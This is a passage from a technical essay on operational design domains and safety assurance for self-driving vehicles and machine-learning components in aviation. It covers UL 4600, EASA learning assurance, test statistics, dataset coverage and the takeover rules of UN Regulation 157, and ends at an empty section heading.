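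When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer has to find the cause and respond. Ratiu and colleagues list responses that range from driving more slowly, through geofences that shrink the domain, to grounding the fleet. They warn that this might fail because leading indicators may give too little time to act, and because there may be no sufficient set of indicators in an open world. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, which is a useful check but works only after a loss. If the fleet suffers a serious loss and none of the lower-level indicators has crossed its threshold, the developer knows that the set was inadequate.

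### The assessor's job and the missing risk limit

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The resulting report states how far the case conforms to the standard without revealing the case's contents, which protects trade secrets. A city council with only this report therefore cannot tell how the developer argued for a particular exclusion from the ODD, and should ask for that part of the argument separately.

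Assessors have begun to work from templates. Wagner and Carlan (2024) published the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, which includes a standard argument structure for developers to expand. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a method for comparing a developer's argument with safety cases that others have already reviewed, then evaluating the quality of the evidence. Wagner has applied it to cases from several developers. The comparison should quickly reveal a missing branch of the argument, as long as the template has that branch.

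The developer, not the assessor or the standard, determines how much risk is acceptable. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 sets no acceptable risk level and has no pass/fail criteria for safety. Under the standard, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", which the developer writes. One company could set its limit at 1 serious crash per million hours and another at 10, and both could conform.

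UL can reasonably defend not setting a figure, because it intends the standard for mining and farm vehicles as well as robotaxis, and no single figure would suit them all. It expects later standards for particular products to build on this one, and it leaves the level of risk that society should accept to law and policy. But a certification claim needs a number or some other criterion, so whoever accepts the claim has to check where the criterion came from.

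### What a clean test record proves

Once someone has set a limit, the developer needs evidence that the system meets it. Suppose the shuttle misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.*

For 3,000 encounters, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the shuttle missed people more often than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a miss. Its true miss rate may be far lower, but the test was too short to show it.

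Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 3/1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the numerator from 3 to about 4.74 and the required distance to 435 million miles.

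The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the test conditions resemble service conditions. Three thousand encounters with the same ten actors on one sunny afternoon provide much less information than three thousand independent trials under service conditions. Strictly speaking, a new software version resets the trial count to zero unless the developer can argue that the change does not matter.

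The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 150 of the shuttle's 3,000 encounters took place in rain, the limit for rain alone is 3/150, or 1 in 50, which is twenty times weaker. Kalra and Paddock's fleet would need 275 million rainy miles to demonstrate the same rate separately for rain. If 5% of its miles were rainy, it would need to drive 5.5 billion miles in all.

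### One domain with two levels of risk

The mixture of driving conditions matters as much after launch, because a fleet may move to a rainier town without leaving its ODD. Suppose a vehicle fails once per million km in dry weather and ten times per million km in rain. If 5% of its driving is in rain, it fails 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times per million km, and if 40% is in rain, it fails 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 times.

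John Musa, a software engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the idea of an operational profile for telephone switching and other software in the early 1990s. He recommended listing the operations that users perform, estimating how often they perform each one, and testing them in the same proportions. The failure rate in testing then predicts the failure rate in use, as long as users behave as expected.

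With more than two driving conditions, the developer adds a term to the sum for each. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs* similarly breaks the risk of an ODD into the risks of its scenarios. Musa's proportional testing needs some adjustment here, because rare conditions would receive few tests even though they may cause much of the harm. A developer can test more often in rain than it expects to drive in rain, estimate the rate for each condition separately, and then weight each rate by how often it expects to drive in that condition.

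Failures also differ in severity. *When and How Severely* (2026), which examines AI models that drive from camera images and language, proposes recording two numbers for each scenario in an ODD: the threshold at which the error in the planned path first exceeds a set budget, and how often the resulting errors are severe. Stop signals and passing manoeuvres had the same threshold, so the threshold alone would not have shown that errors were severe at stop signals and mild when passing.

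A developer can include the operational profile in the claim. With a limit of 2 failures per million km, the vehicle in the rain example stays within the limit as long as rain makes up no more than one ninth of the driving. The claim would state the ODD and this maximum share, and the share would become an SPI that the operator checks every month. If the claim instead requires every condition to meet the limit, this vehicle fails, and the developer would have to slow it down in rain, improve it, or exclude rain and justify the exclusion.

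### Comparison with human drivers

Because UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, developers often use the human crash rate as the limit. The comparison is fair only if the human and automated rates come from the same roads and conditions. Suppose people crash 2 times per million km across all roads but 0.8 times per million km on motorways. An automated system that drives only on motorways and crashes once per million km has half the human crash rate for all roads, but it crashes 25% more often than people do on motorways.

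Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published studies that try to compare its cars with human drivers under similar conditions. One, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. The team took Waymo's crashes from the reports the company must file with the federal regulator, and compared them with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle, types of road and locations. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes in which anyone reported an injury, an airbag deployed, or someone probably suffered a serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%.

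This is strong evidence for a claim about the places and roads where the cars drove, but it does not extend to deaths. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. The comparison also matches vehicle, road and location, but not time of day or weather. If a service pauses in heavy storms while human drivers continue, part of its advantage comes from the conditions it avoids. That may benefit its passengers, but it is not evidence of how well the cars drive in storms.

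Koopman and Widen do not accept a lower average crash rate as sufficient, and they consider a comparable human baseline hard to establish. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, and a crash count would not include a blocked fire engine. Eleven of the 74 incidents were around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. A city-wide average could improve while the risk in one neighbourhood rose, so an authority may want separate limits for places or groups as well as an overall limit.

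### Widening the domain

A company that has made its safety case for one domain will usually want to expand that domain. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) calls for reviewing each update to an ODD and analyzing its effects on safety and compliance. Fraunhofer IESE's *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls keeping a system safe across such transitions challenging and crucial. The developer has to ask which conditions each piece of evidence depended on. The table gives a rough division of the evidence for a robotaxi that so far drives only on the streets of one snow-free city.

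| Addition | Evidence likely to carry over | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | Reliability of computers and sensors; short-range detection; protection against hacking | Long-range detection; merging and lane changes at speed; where and how to stop safely; human crash rates on motorways |
| Snow | Map of permanent features; knowledge of traffic rules; driving in clear weather | Sensing through falling snow; grip and braking; driving with hidden lane markings; behaviour of people on snowy streets |
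| A new city | Vehicle hardware; braking; driving on similar streets in similar weather | Map; local signs, signals and customs; dealings with emergency services; operational profile; local human crash rates |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 16 m to stop from 50 km/h but 78 m from 110 km/h on a motorway. Evidence that its sensors recognise a pedestrian at 40 m still holds but is no longer sufficient at that speed. The fallback also has to change, because a stop in lane that is tolerable on a quiet street may cause a serious crash on a motorway.

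Developers have to test snow together with everything the domain already allows, such as darkness, cyclists and steep hills. In a new city, much of the change is in rules and habits. An American car may encounter traffic lights mounted horizontally, or a stop sign with an unfamiliar exception for drivers turning right.

The carried-over evidence also depends on the software. Training the model on snow may change how it detects pedestrians on dry roads, and the developer then has to repeat at least some of the tests for the old domain. Even if the software has not changed, pooling the results can mislead. If a fleet has driven 10 million km in its old city and 100,000 km in a new one, all without a serious crash, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 serious crashes per million km for the combined distance, but 30 for the new city alone. An assessor should ask for the second figure, and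 for reasons to count experience in the old city towards the new one.

Moving to a new city can undermine a safety case even if the ODD stays the same. In UL's snow example, the developer excluded snow and argued that it was too rare for the emergency stops to matter. Suppose that driving in unexpected snow and then stopping in lane causes 400 serious crashes per million hours, and that the fleet encounters such snow in one hour out of 2,000. This adds 0.2 serious crashes per million hours to the overall risk. In a city where the fleet encounters unexpected snow in one hour out of 50, it adds 8. The developer would have to justify the exclusion again, even though it had not widened the ODD.

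## How aviation guidance carries the domain into a learned component

The safety argument for a driverless shuttle or an airliner eventually has to cover a component that engineers trained instead of programmed, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians or runways in camera images. In conventional aviation software, engineers break requirements down until they can trace each piece of code to one of them. If the domain includes landings in mist, they can point to the code that handles mist. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights that a training program adjusted until the outputs fitted a set of examples.

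The engineers therefore have to choose training and test examples that cover the written domain. If the domain includes mist but the training images show only clear days, the network has had no chance to learn about mist. If the test images also show only clear days, testing won't reveal the gap before the first landing in mist.

EASA addresses learned components through *learning assurance*, which extends the methods aviation already uses to find errors in ordinary software. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions a developer takes to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and tolerates disturbances.

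### From the concept of operations to the test results

Consider an invented runway detector for a regional airliner. A camera in the nose takes pictures during the approach, a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each picture, and ordinary software turns the corners into guidance on a display. The pilots fly the landing. (EASA's concept paper includes a use case of this kind, a visual landing guidance system from CoDANN, its joint project with the Swiss company Daedalean.)

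Issue 02 of the concept paper (March 2024) sets numbered objectives for each step from the idea to the tested network. The table shows how the main objectives apply to the runway detector.

| Step | Objectives | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | CO-01, CO-02, CO-04 | Pilots use the guidance on final approach and stay in charge |
| Operational domain of the system | CO-04 | Daylight approaches to paved runways at 40 listed airports, with visibility of at least 5 km |
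| Division into functions | CO-06 | Only the marking of runway corners uses a trained model |
| ODD of the AI/ML constituent | DA-03, DA-07 | The same conditions, plus limits on image brightness, contrast and blur |
| Data requirements | DA-04 | Known origin for every image; corner labels accurate to two pixels |
| Datasets | DM-01 to DM-07 | Images from all 40 airports, divided into training, validation and test sets |
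| Training | LM-01 to LM-07 | Choice of network, limits on its error, records of each training run |
| Verification | LM-08 to LM-13 | Error rate on the test set; behaviour with sensor noise, at the edges of the ODD and in bad weather |

EASA separates the operational domain from the ODD because a description that suits pilots is too coarse for the people who collect images. Visibility of 5 km is a useful description for a pilot, but the network receives pixels, which vibration can blur even on a clear day. Objective DA-03 therefore requires the developer to define the parameters of the ODD and trace them, where applicable, to those of the operational domain.

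The network's ODD need not match the aircraft's operational domain. If the network performs well enough only when visibility is at least 8 km, the developer may restrict the ODD to those conditions while the operational domain still extends down to 5 km. Another part of the system, or the pilots, must then handle flight in visibility between 5 and 8 km. Occasionally the ODD is wider than the operational domain, for instance if training on images from 3 km visibility makes the network better at 5 km.

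Under DM-06, the developer divides the images into three sets. The developer uses the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to help choose between versions, and holds back the test set until the end. The developer then uses the test set first on the trained model and again on the version that will run on the aircraft's computer. If the developer changes the data or the training because of the test results, a new test set may be needed, because the old one has been used to make design decisions.

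The component team also has to keep the people responsible for the whole aircraft informed. If the team discovers that a wet runway in low sun causes the network to make errors, and excludes that combination from the ODD, objectives DA-08 and DA-09 require it to pass on the new requirement and determine its effect on the safety assessment. Otherwise those people would go on assuming that the detector works in those conditions. Similarly, EASA does not yet accept systems that continue to learn in service, because their weights would change and the test results would no longer apply.

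EASA sets these objectives but doesn't prescribe how to write the two domains. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a procedure in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). They borrow the tabular format of ISO 34503 from the car industry. Each row names an attribute, gives its value and unit, and marks it as included or excluded. For the ODD of the learned component, they add columns for each attribute's statistical distribution and the sensor that measures it.

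The distribution column adds the operational profile to the domain description. Two developers could both write "visibility 5 to 50 km" and collect very different images, one mostly at 10 km and the other mostly at 40 km. Any statistical guarantee about the network's error rate assumes that the images in service come from the same distribution as the test images, so an assessor needs to know which distribution the developer intended. The sensor column identifies attributes that no instrument on board measures. Weather may be visible in an image without anyone recording it as a number, in which case the developer has to record it while collecting the data.

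Werner and colleagues assume that an attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and they require the developer to validate that assumption. This works like the permissive default in road-vehicle descriptions, which has no such requirement. Validation is easy for attributes that someone considered and dismissed, but it is hard to see how a developer could validate the assumption for an attribute that never came up.

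Werner and colleagues applied the framework to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress data, and report a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same use. This is some evidence that the procedure prompts people to write down more, but it does not show that the extra detail makes the system safer. They also state that their framework covers too few of EASA's objectives for a complete assurance case.

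### The move from guidance to rules

EASA presented Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. Its notice of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, contains the detailed specifications, which EASA intends first for the fields of aviation listed in Article 108 of the EU's AI Act, and later for others. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them (EASA's Levels 1 and 2). It would therefore cover the runway detector.

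The second notice, due in 2026, is to set out rules for each field. EASA's outline of the task lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, drone airspace and aerodromes, among others. EASA (2026) listed the first notice among its recent work, but not the second, in a paper for a conference of aviation directors in September 2026.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper was published on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, and Level 3 systems, whose human user may be far away or absent. These additions affect how a developer carries a domain into a component. A system that learns by trial and error in a simulator has no fixed collection of labelled images, so the simulator's scenarios have to represent the domain instead. At Level 3, there may also be no pilot on board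 to notice that the mist has thickened.

The aviation industry is writing its own process standard, which SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, as ED-324. A draft existed in February 2023, but three years later Werner and colleagues still listed both documents as forthcoming, with first publication due in 2026. Meanwhile, developers have had to choose many of their own methods and persuade EASA to accept them project by project.

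### Sixteen million kinds of landing

Suppose the team describes the runway detector's ODD with twelve attributes: distance from the runway, sideways offset, angle of descent, bank angle, height of the sun, direction of the sun, visibility, precipitation, runway surface, condition of the painted markings, surrounding terrain and camera blur. If each attribute has four classes, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations.

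One method in EASA's guidance for checking *completeness* is to divide the domain into cells like these and count the data points in each. A set of 10,000 images can occupy at most 0.06% of the cells. Some combinations are impossible, such as heavy snowfall with visibility of 50 km, but even if nine tenths were impossible, about 1.7 million cells would remain.

The team could improve this figure without taking another picture. With two classes per attribute instead of four, there would be only 4,096 cells, and 10,000 images could fill them all. A completeness percentage therefore means little until an assessor knows how the team chose the classes. Merging light and heavy rain is reasonable only with evidence that the network responds to both in the same way.

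Software testers often settle for *pairwise coverage*, in which every class of each attribute appears at least once with every class of every other attribute. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of classes, for a total of 1,056 combinations. A single image covers 66 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all.

Pairwise coverage is a sensible minimum, because it would reveal that nobody had photographed a snow-covered runway in low sun. It will miss failures that need three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet surface and worn markings. Covering all 14,080 combinations of three attributes is still feasible. However, one image per combination can only reveal a failure that happens nearly every time. It cannot show whether the network fails on 1% or 10% of such images.

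*Representativeness* is a separate requirement. In EASA's guidance, it means the developer has sampled the data independently and from the right distribution. For simple attributes such as altitude or time of day, a developer can compare the dataset with the expected operations using standard statistical tests. If 12% of the airline's approaches take place in rain but only 5% of the images do, a chi-square test on a large dataset will detect the difference.

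Tests on one attribute at a time can miss gaps in how attributes combine. If all the rainy images come from one coastal airport, the totals for rain and for each airport can still match the airline's operations, even though the training data contains no rain anywhere else. EASA also notes that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. For such data it mentions a method from the CoDANN report, a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. The developer can check, without labelling the images, that the function gives high values for suitable datasets and low values for unsuitable ones, but must still find unsuitable datasets that resemble the ones likely to cause trouble.

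Making a dataset more complete can make it less representative. If low sun on a snow-covered runway occurs in one approach in 10,000, a representative set of 10,000 images will contain about one example. Adding 300 more to learn about this condition makes the set less representative. EASA wants developers to attend to both properties in all three datasets, which is hard to do with a single collection of affordable size. The practical solution is to measure the error rate for the rare condition separately and weight it by how often the condition occurs, as with a car's tests in rain.

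MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) was a research project on these checks under the EU's Horizon Europe programme. One of several tools described in its interim report, principal component analysis, compresses many attributes into a plot with two or three dimensions, where gaps or clusters may indicate missing data. The plot is only a prompt for further investigation, because twelve attributes reduced to two dimensions can look evenly filled even when whole combinations of attributes are absent. EASA reports MLEAP's conclusion that developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and extensive expert judgement. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a single completeness score and expect an argument that the data are complete.

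### What ten thousand test images establish

Objective LM-04 requires developers to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound limits the gap between the error rate that the developer measured and the one to expect in operation, with a stated probability. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory. For a model trained on n examples,

*gap < √{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n},*

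where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The quantity d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible a family of models is, that is, how many different patterns it could fit. A very flexible family can fit its training data perfectly by memorising it, which shows nothing about new data.

For a large network, the formula's bound is too loose to be useful. If d is 1 million and the developer has 1 million training images, the gap could be as much as 83 percentage points. With 100 million images, it could still be as much as 23 points, and reducing that limit to 1.4 points would take more than 60 billion images. EASA acknowledges the problem, citing CoDANN's finding that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data.

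The developer can avoid this dependence on d by using a separate test set. Because the network did not learn from the test images, its flexibility no longer matters. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, then gives

*P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).*

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05, so ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 independent images, ε is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.014. If the detector misplaces the runway in 50 of the 10,000 images, its measured error rate is 0.5%, and the true rate could be as high as about 1.9%.

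The inequality holds whatever the true error rate is, so its margin is wider than necessary when errors are rare. If the detector made no mistakes at all, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000. Both figures assume that the images are independent. But the 10,000 images might come from 200 approaches, with 50 pictures each. Pictures taken a second apart show the same runway, sun and clouds, and in the worst case the detector succeeds or fails on all 50 together. The developer then has only 200 independent trials, and ε grows to almost 10 percentage points.

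For safety-related applications, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets. Read literally, that would allow one frame of a landing to go into the training set and the next frame into the test set. A careful developer would divide the data by flight, or even keep a few airports entirely for testing. Testing on separate airports also shows whether the network has learned to recognise runways in general or only the 40 it has seen.

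### What must supply the rest

Certification rules for large aircraft require more severe failures to be rarer. The usual targets are at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, one hazardous failure per 10 million and one major failure per 100,000. If we assume for simplicity that the airliner makes one approach per flight hour and that a misleading display counts as a major failure, the detector may mislead the pilots in at most one approach in 100,000. The test with 50 errors can't rule out an error rate of nearly 2 in 100 images. To demonstrate the target by testing alone, the developer would need about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure, or 3 billion if a misleading display counted as catastrophic.

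Combining successive images can narrow the gap by removing isolated mistakes, but it gives little protection against a condition that the network handles badly for half a minute. Suppose the detector errs on 1.9% of images and the display changes only after five wrong images in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of a given run of five errors would be 0.019⁵, or about 2.5 in a billion. But the same glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next four, so the actual chance is probably higher.

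A second source of information is more promising. The aircraft could compare the runway position from the camera with its satellite position and a runway database, and remove the guidance when they disagree. If the detector is misleading in 2% of approaches, the check can miss at most one in 2,000 of those cases to meet the target of one in 100,000. The trained network then reduces the risk of misleading guidance by a factor of 50, and the check reduces it by a further factor of 2,000. The developer also has to show that the network and the check do not fail together, as they might if both relied on the same outdated runway map.

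Aviation regulators rely on how rigorously the developer wrote and checked ordinary software, which has not traditionally been assigned a failure rate. They grade that rigour in levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA uses these levels to restrict learned components. Until it has more experience, it will accept supervised learning only if the AI/ML constituent contains no items at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, which works without labelled training data, it will accept only level D, partly because bounds such as those in LM-04 are harder to obtain. It also rules out lowering the level of any item inside the constituent, so a developer cannot use a backup to justify developing a network less rigorously.

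These restrictions are reasonable given the figures above. They also limit what a domain can contribute. A developer can use a detailed ODD to decide which images to collect, but 10,000 images cannot support a claimed rate of one in a billion, however detailed the ODD is.

In some applications, the architecture can also guard against errors that a neural network introduces. ACAS X, a next-generation system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, looks up its advice in precalculated tables that are too large for current certified computers. Neural networks can compress the tables, but they introduce errors. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, called Safety Net, that uses less memory than the tables while ensuring that the compressed data stay correct. The developer can check the network against the original tables, but the runway detector has no equivalent table of correct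 answers for every image that a camera might take.

### Data inside the limits that should be outside

All of this assumes the twelve attributes are the right ones. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), who work in industry and at NASA, examine how data can violate that assumption in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Their approach is one of the foundations of the ARP6983 and ED-324 standard.

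One example is a learned component that helps during take-off. Its ODD covers airspeeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers don't have enough take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of zero and above. An input from a runway 500 feet below sea level is valid for the component but an *outlier* for the model, so the component needs another way to handle it.

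Inputs well inside the limits are *nominal*. At an *edge case*, one parameter takes its highest or lowest permitted value, and at a *corner case* more than one does. (The paper formally defines a corner case as having "at least one" extreme value, but all its examples have two.) Some corners are impossible. For example, an aircraft cannot stand still at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high. A developer who tested only the limits of each parameter would waste effort on impossible corners, but one who removed corners carelessly might also exclude conditions found at a real airport.

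Errors in data processing can produce what Kaakai and colleagues call *inliers*. For example, if a scaling error makes a record from 20,000 feet read 2,000 feet, the record looks like an ordinary take-off, and the model learns a response that suits a much higher altitude. Checking values against the domain's limits will not catch this error. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent sources, such as two different altitude sensors.

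The most troublesome category is *novelty*, meaning data that satisfy every listed limit but would fall outside the domain if the developer had listed one more parameter. The take-off domain omits air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model can therefore receive an ordinary-looking pair of values and give a response suited to different conditions.

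Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitoring may be unable to detect such data in operation, because if a monitor could recognise the missing feature, the developers would have known about it and put it in the ODD. For the runway detector, the missing feature might be a new solar farm beside the runway, whose panels reflect the sky in long bright rectangles. Distance, sun, visibility and terrain would all be within their classes. The aircraft might still detect the error from its effects if the detector placed the runway somewhere physically impossible, but not if it placed the runway in a plausible position 200 metres to the left.

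Developers usually discover these gaps through testing, ODD reviews or experience in service, and then add a parameter or move a limit. A domain can also be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a domain that stops there either excludes them deliberately or reflects a forgotten requirement, and readers cannot tell which from the numbers alone. In 2023 aviation standards had no process for verifying that data cover the ODD of a learned component, and Kaakai and colleagues planned to develop one.

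### A domain computed from recorded data

Because experts may forget parameters and combinations, a developer might prefer to start from records of real operations. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), also at DLR, give a method for this in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. The method scores any set of conditions between 0 and 1 according to how close they are to recorded ones.

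The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the records into those that belong in the domain and those known to lie outside it, and set some of the first group aside for calibration.
2. Merge records that differ by less than the resolution of the recording instruments.
3. Place a bell-shaped hill on each remaining record that belongs in the domain. Its height is 1 at the record and falls with distance. Records with close neighbours get wide hills, and isolated ones get narrow hills.
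4. Combine the heights of all the hills at a point x into one score, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).
5. If the score at a record known to lie outside the domain is too high, shrink the hill that contributes most to it, and repeat until all such records are below a set limit.
6. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of such records, for example 10%. Conditions belong to the domain if their score reaches the threshold.

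If two hills have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at some point and the others are negligible there, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The result does not depend on the order of the records, and repeated runs on the same data give the same domain, which helps an assessor reproduce it.

The method can also represent holes. A simpler technique draws the tightest convex surface around all the records, so it includes any empty region in the middle. When Christensen and colleagues removed one region from a collision-avoidance dataset, the convex surface wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when they supplied records marking the region as excluded.

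They then tested the method on prototypes of the vertical and horizontal parts of ACAS X, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. Experts had specified the domain of each part, so the team could compare the computed domain with the specified one. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the domain were inside it. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid records, the computed domain contained only 59% of the test points inside the specified vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one.

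These results bear on the worry that certification based on a data-derived domain covers the conditions someone recorded rather than those the aircraft must handle. The 10% budget applies to future records that resemble the old ones. It does not limit how much of the intended domain the method leaves out, which in this test was 41% and 54% of the points. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to large parts of the known domain having no recorded states. A collision-avoidance system exists for rare encounters, so a region missing from the records may be where the aircraft needs the system.

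The opposite error, including unsafe conditions in the domain, is more dangerous. Christensen and colleagues state that their domain reflects how dense the data are rather than whether operation is safe. If recorded flights regularly include a risky approach, the method puts that approach inside the domain unless someone labels it as excluded. They have not tested the method with mislabelled records or with conditions that change between development and operation, and they offer the result as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case. The method also became unreliable with sparse data in five dimensions, far fewer than camera images have. The region at a fixed threshold then depended heavily on the width chosen for the hills.

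Checking whether the runway team's images cover the ODD can also be circular. If the team computes the ODD from those images, they will cover it very well, because the team drew the boundary around them. The completeness check is informative only if the boundary comes from somewhere else, such as the airline's list of airports and the weather there.

The worry is therefore justified if the computed domain replaces the written one, and much weaker if the developer compares the two. The developer still needs to photograph any conditions that are in the written domain but not in the computed one. If conditions appear only in the computed domain, either the experts forgot them or the crews have been doing something that nobody approved. The comparison still cannot reveal the solar farm unless someone recorded a parameter that distinguishes it.

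A developer can make the same mistake without any algorithm. Where the model performs poorly, EASA allows the ODD to be narrower than the operational domain, and it suggests using the model's performance to decide when to stop refining the ODD. A team could keep narrowing the ODD until only the easy images remained. The trace required by DA-03 makes this visible, because it shows that the airline still plans to land with 5 km visibility while the network's ODD now begins at 8 km. The assessor can then ask what the display will show at 6 km, and how the aircraft will detect that the mist has become too thick for the network.

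## How a system detects that it has left its domain and what it does then

If a runway detector works only in visibility of 8 km or more, something on the aircraft has to detect when visibility drops to 6 km, and the pilots then have to land without the detector's guidance. Any claim limited to an ODD depends on this kind of detection and response, because the claim protects people only while the system stays inside the ODD or leaves it safely.

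A vehicle measures the attributes in its ODD and uses maps or forecasts to predict when one of them will go out of limits. It does not start a trip if conditions are outside the ODD. If it leaves the ODD during a trip, or is about to, it alerts a human to take over. If nobody is there or nobody responds, it performs the fallback itself to reach a minimal risk condition.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

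The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out these steps for a motorway system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver does something else. In SAE's terms this is a Level 3 feature, because the driver must take over on request. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h, which is mostly useful in congested traffic. In June 2022 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted an amendment raising the cap to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), and it took effect in January 2023. The higher cap is available only for cars that can change lanes by themselves while coming to a stop.

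The driver has to switch the system on deliberately, and it may start only if every condition on a list is met. The road must ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather and the road must "allow the operation", but the regulation gives no figures for this, so the carmaker has to set the limits. The car must also pass a self-check and have a working data recorder.

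The driver's state is also one of the conditions. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available, and the car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning and, after at most 15 seconds, prompts the driver to take over.

The United Nations text calls this request a *transition demand*. In general, the system must issue one immediately when any condition on the list stops holding. It must escalate the request within 4 seconds and must switch off any film or game on the car's own displays. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It brakes to a standstill, aiming for no more than 4 m/s², in the safest place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder, or its own lane if it cannot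 change lanes. The driver cannot use the system again until the engine next starts.

These figures determine how early the car has to predict an exit. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver does nothing. At a constant speed v, followed by braking at 4 m/s², the distance is

*10v + v²/(2 × 4).*

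At 60 km/h this is about 200 m, and at 130 km/h about 525 m. The car may slow down while it waits for the driver, which shortens the distance. A map can easily show the end of a motorway half a kilometre ahead.

Fog is harder, because the map does not show it. The regulation treats bad weather, roadworks, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry as unplanned events, for which the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects them. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a fog bank 150 m ahead reaches it in about 4 seconds. If it kept its speed for the full 10 seconds and the driver never responded, it would travel about 375 m in the fog before stopping. The regulation also requires the car to adapt its speed to the weather, so in practice it has to slow down. It still drives for some seconds in conditions that may lie outside its ODD, and the safety argument has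 to cover those seconds.

Regulation 157 largely prevents a carmaker from having the system switch itself off just before a crash and then arguing that the system was no longer driving. The regulation accepts that the system may not avoid every collision outside a few specified situations. Even outside those situations, however, the system must not deactivate, and it must minimise the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

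The UN is now extending this approach to automated driving systems in general. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. According to UN News (2026), the draft requires an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers to keep monitoring performance after launch. A related proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 once an authority has approved the system under the new rules.

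### Outside the limits or unlike the training data

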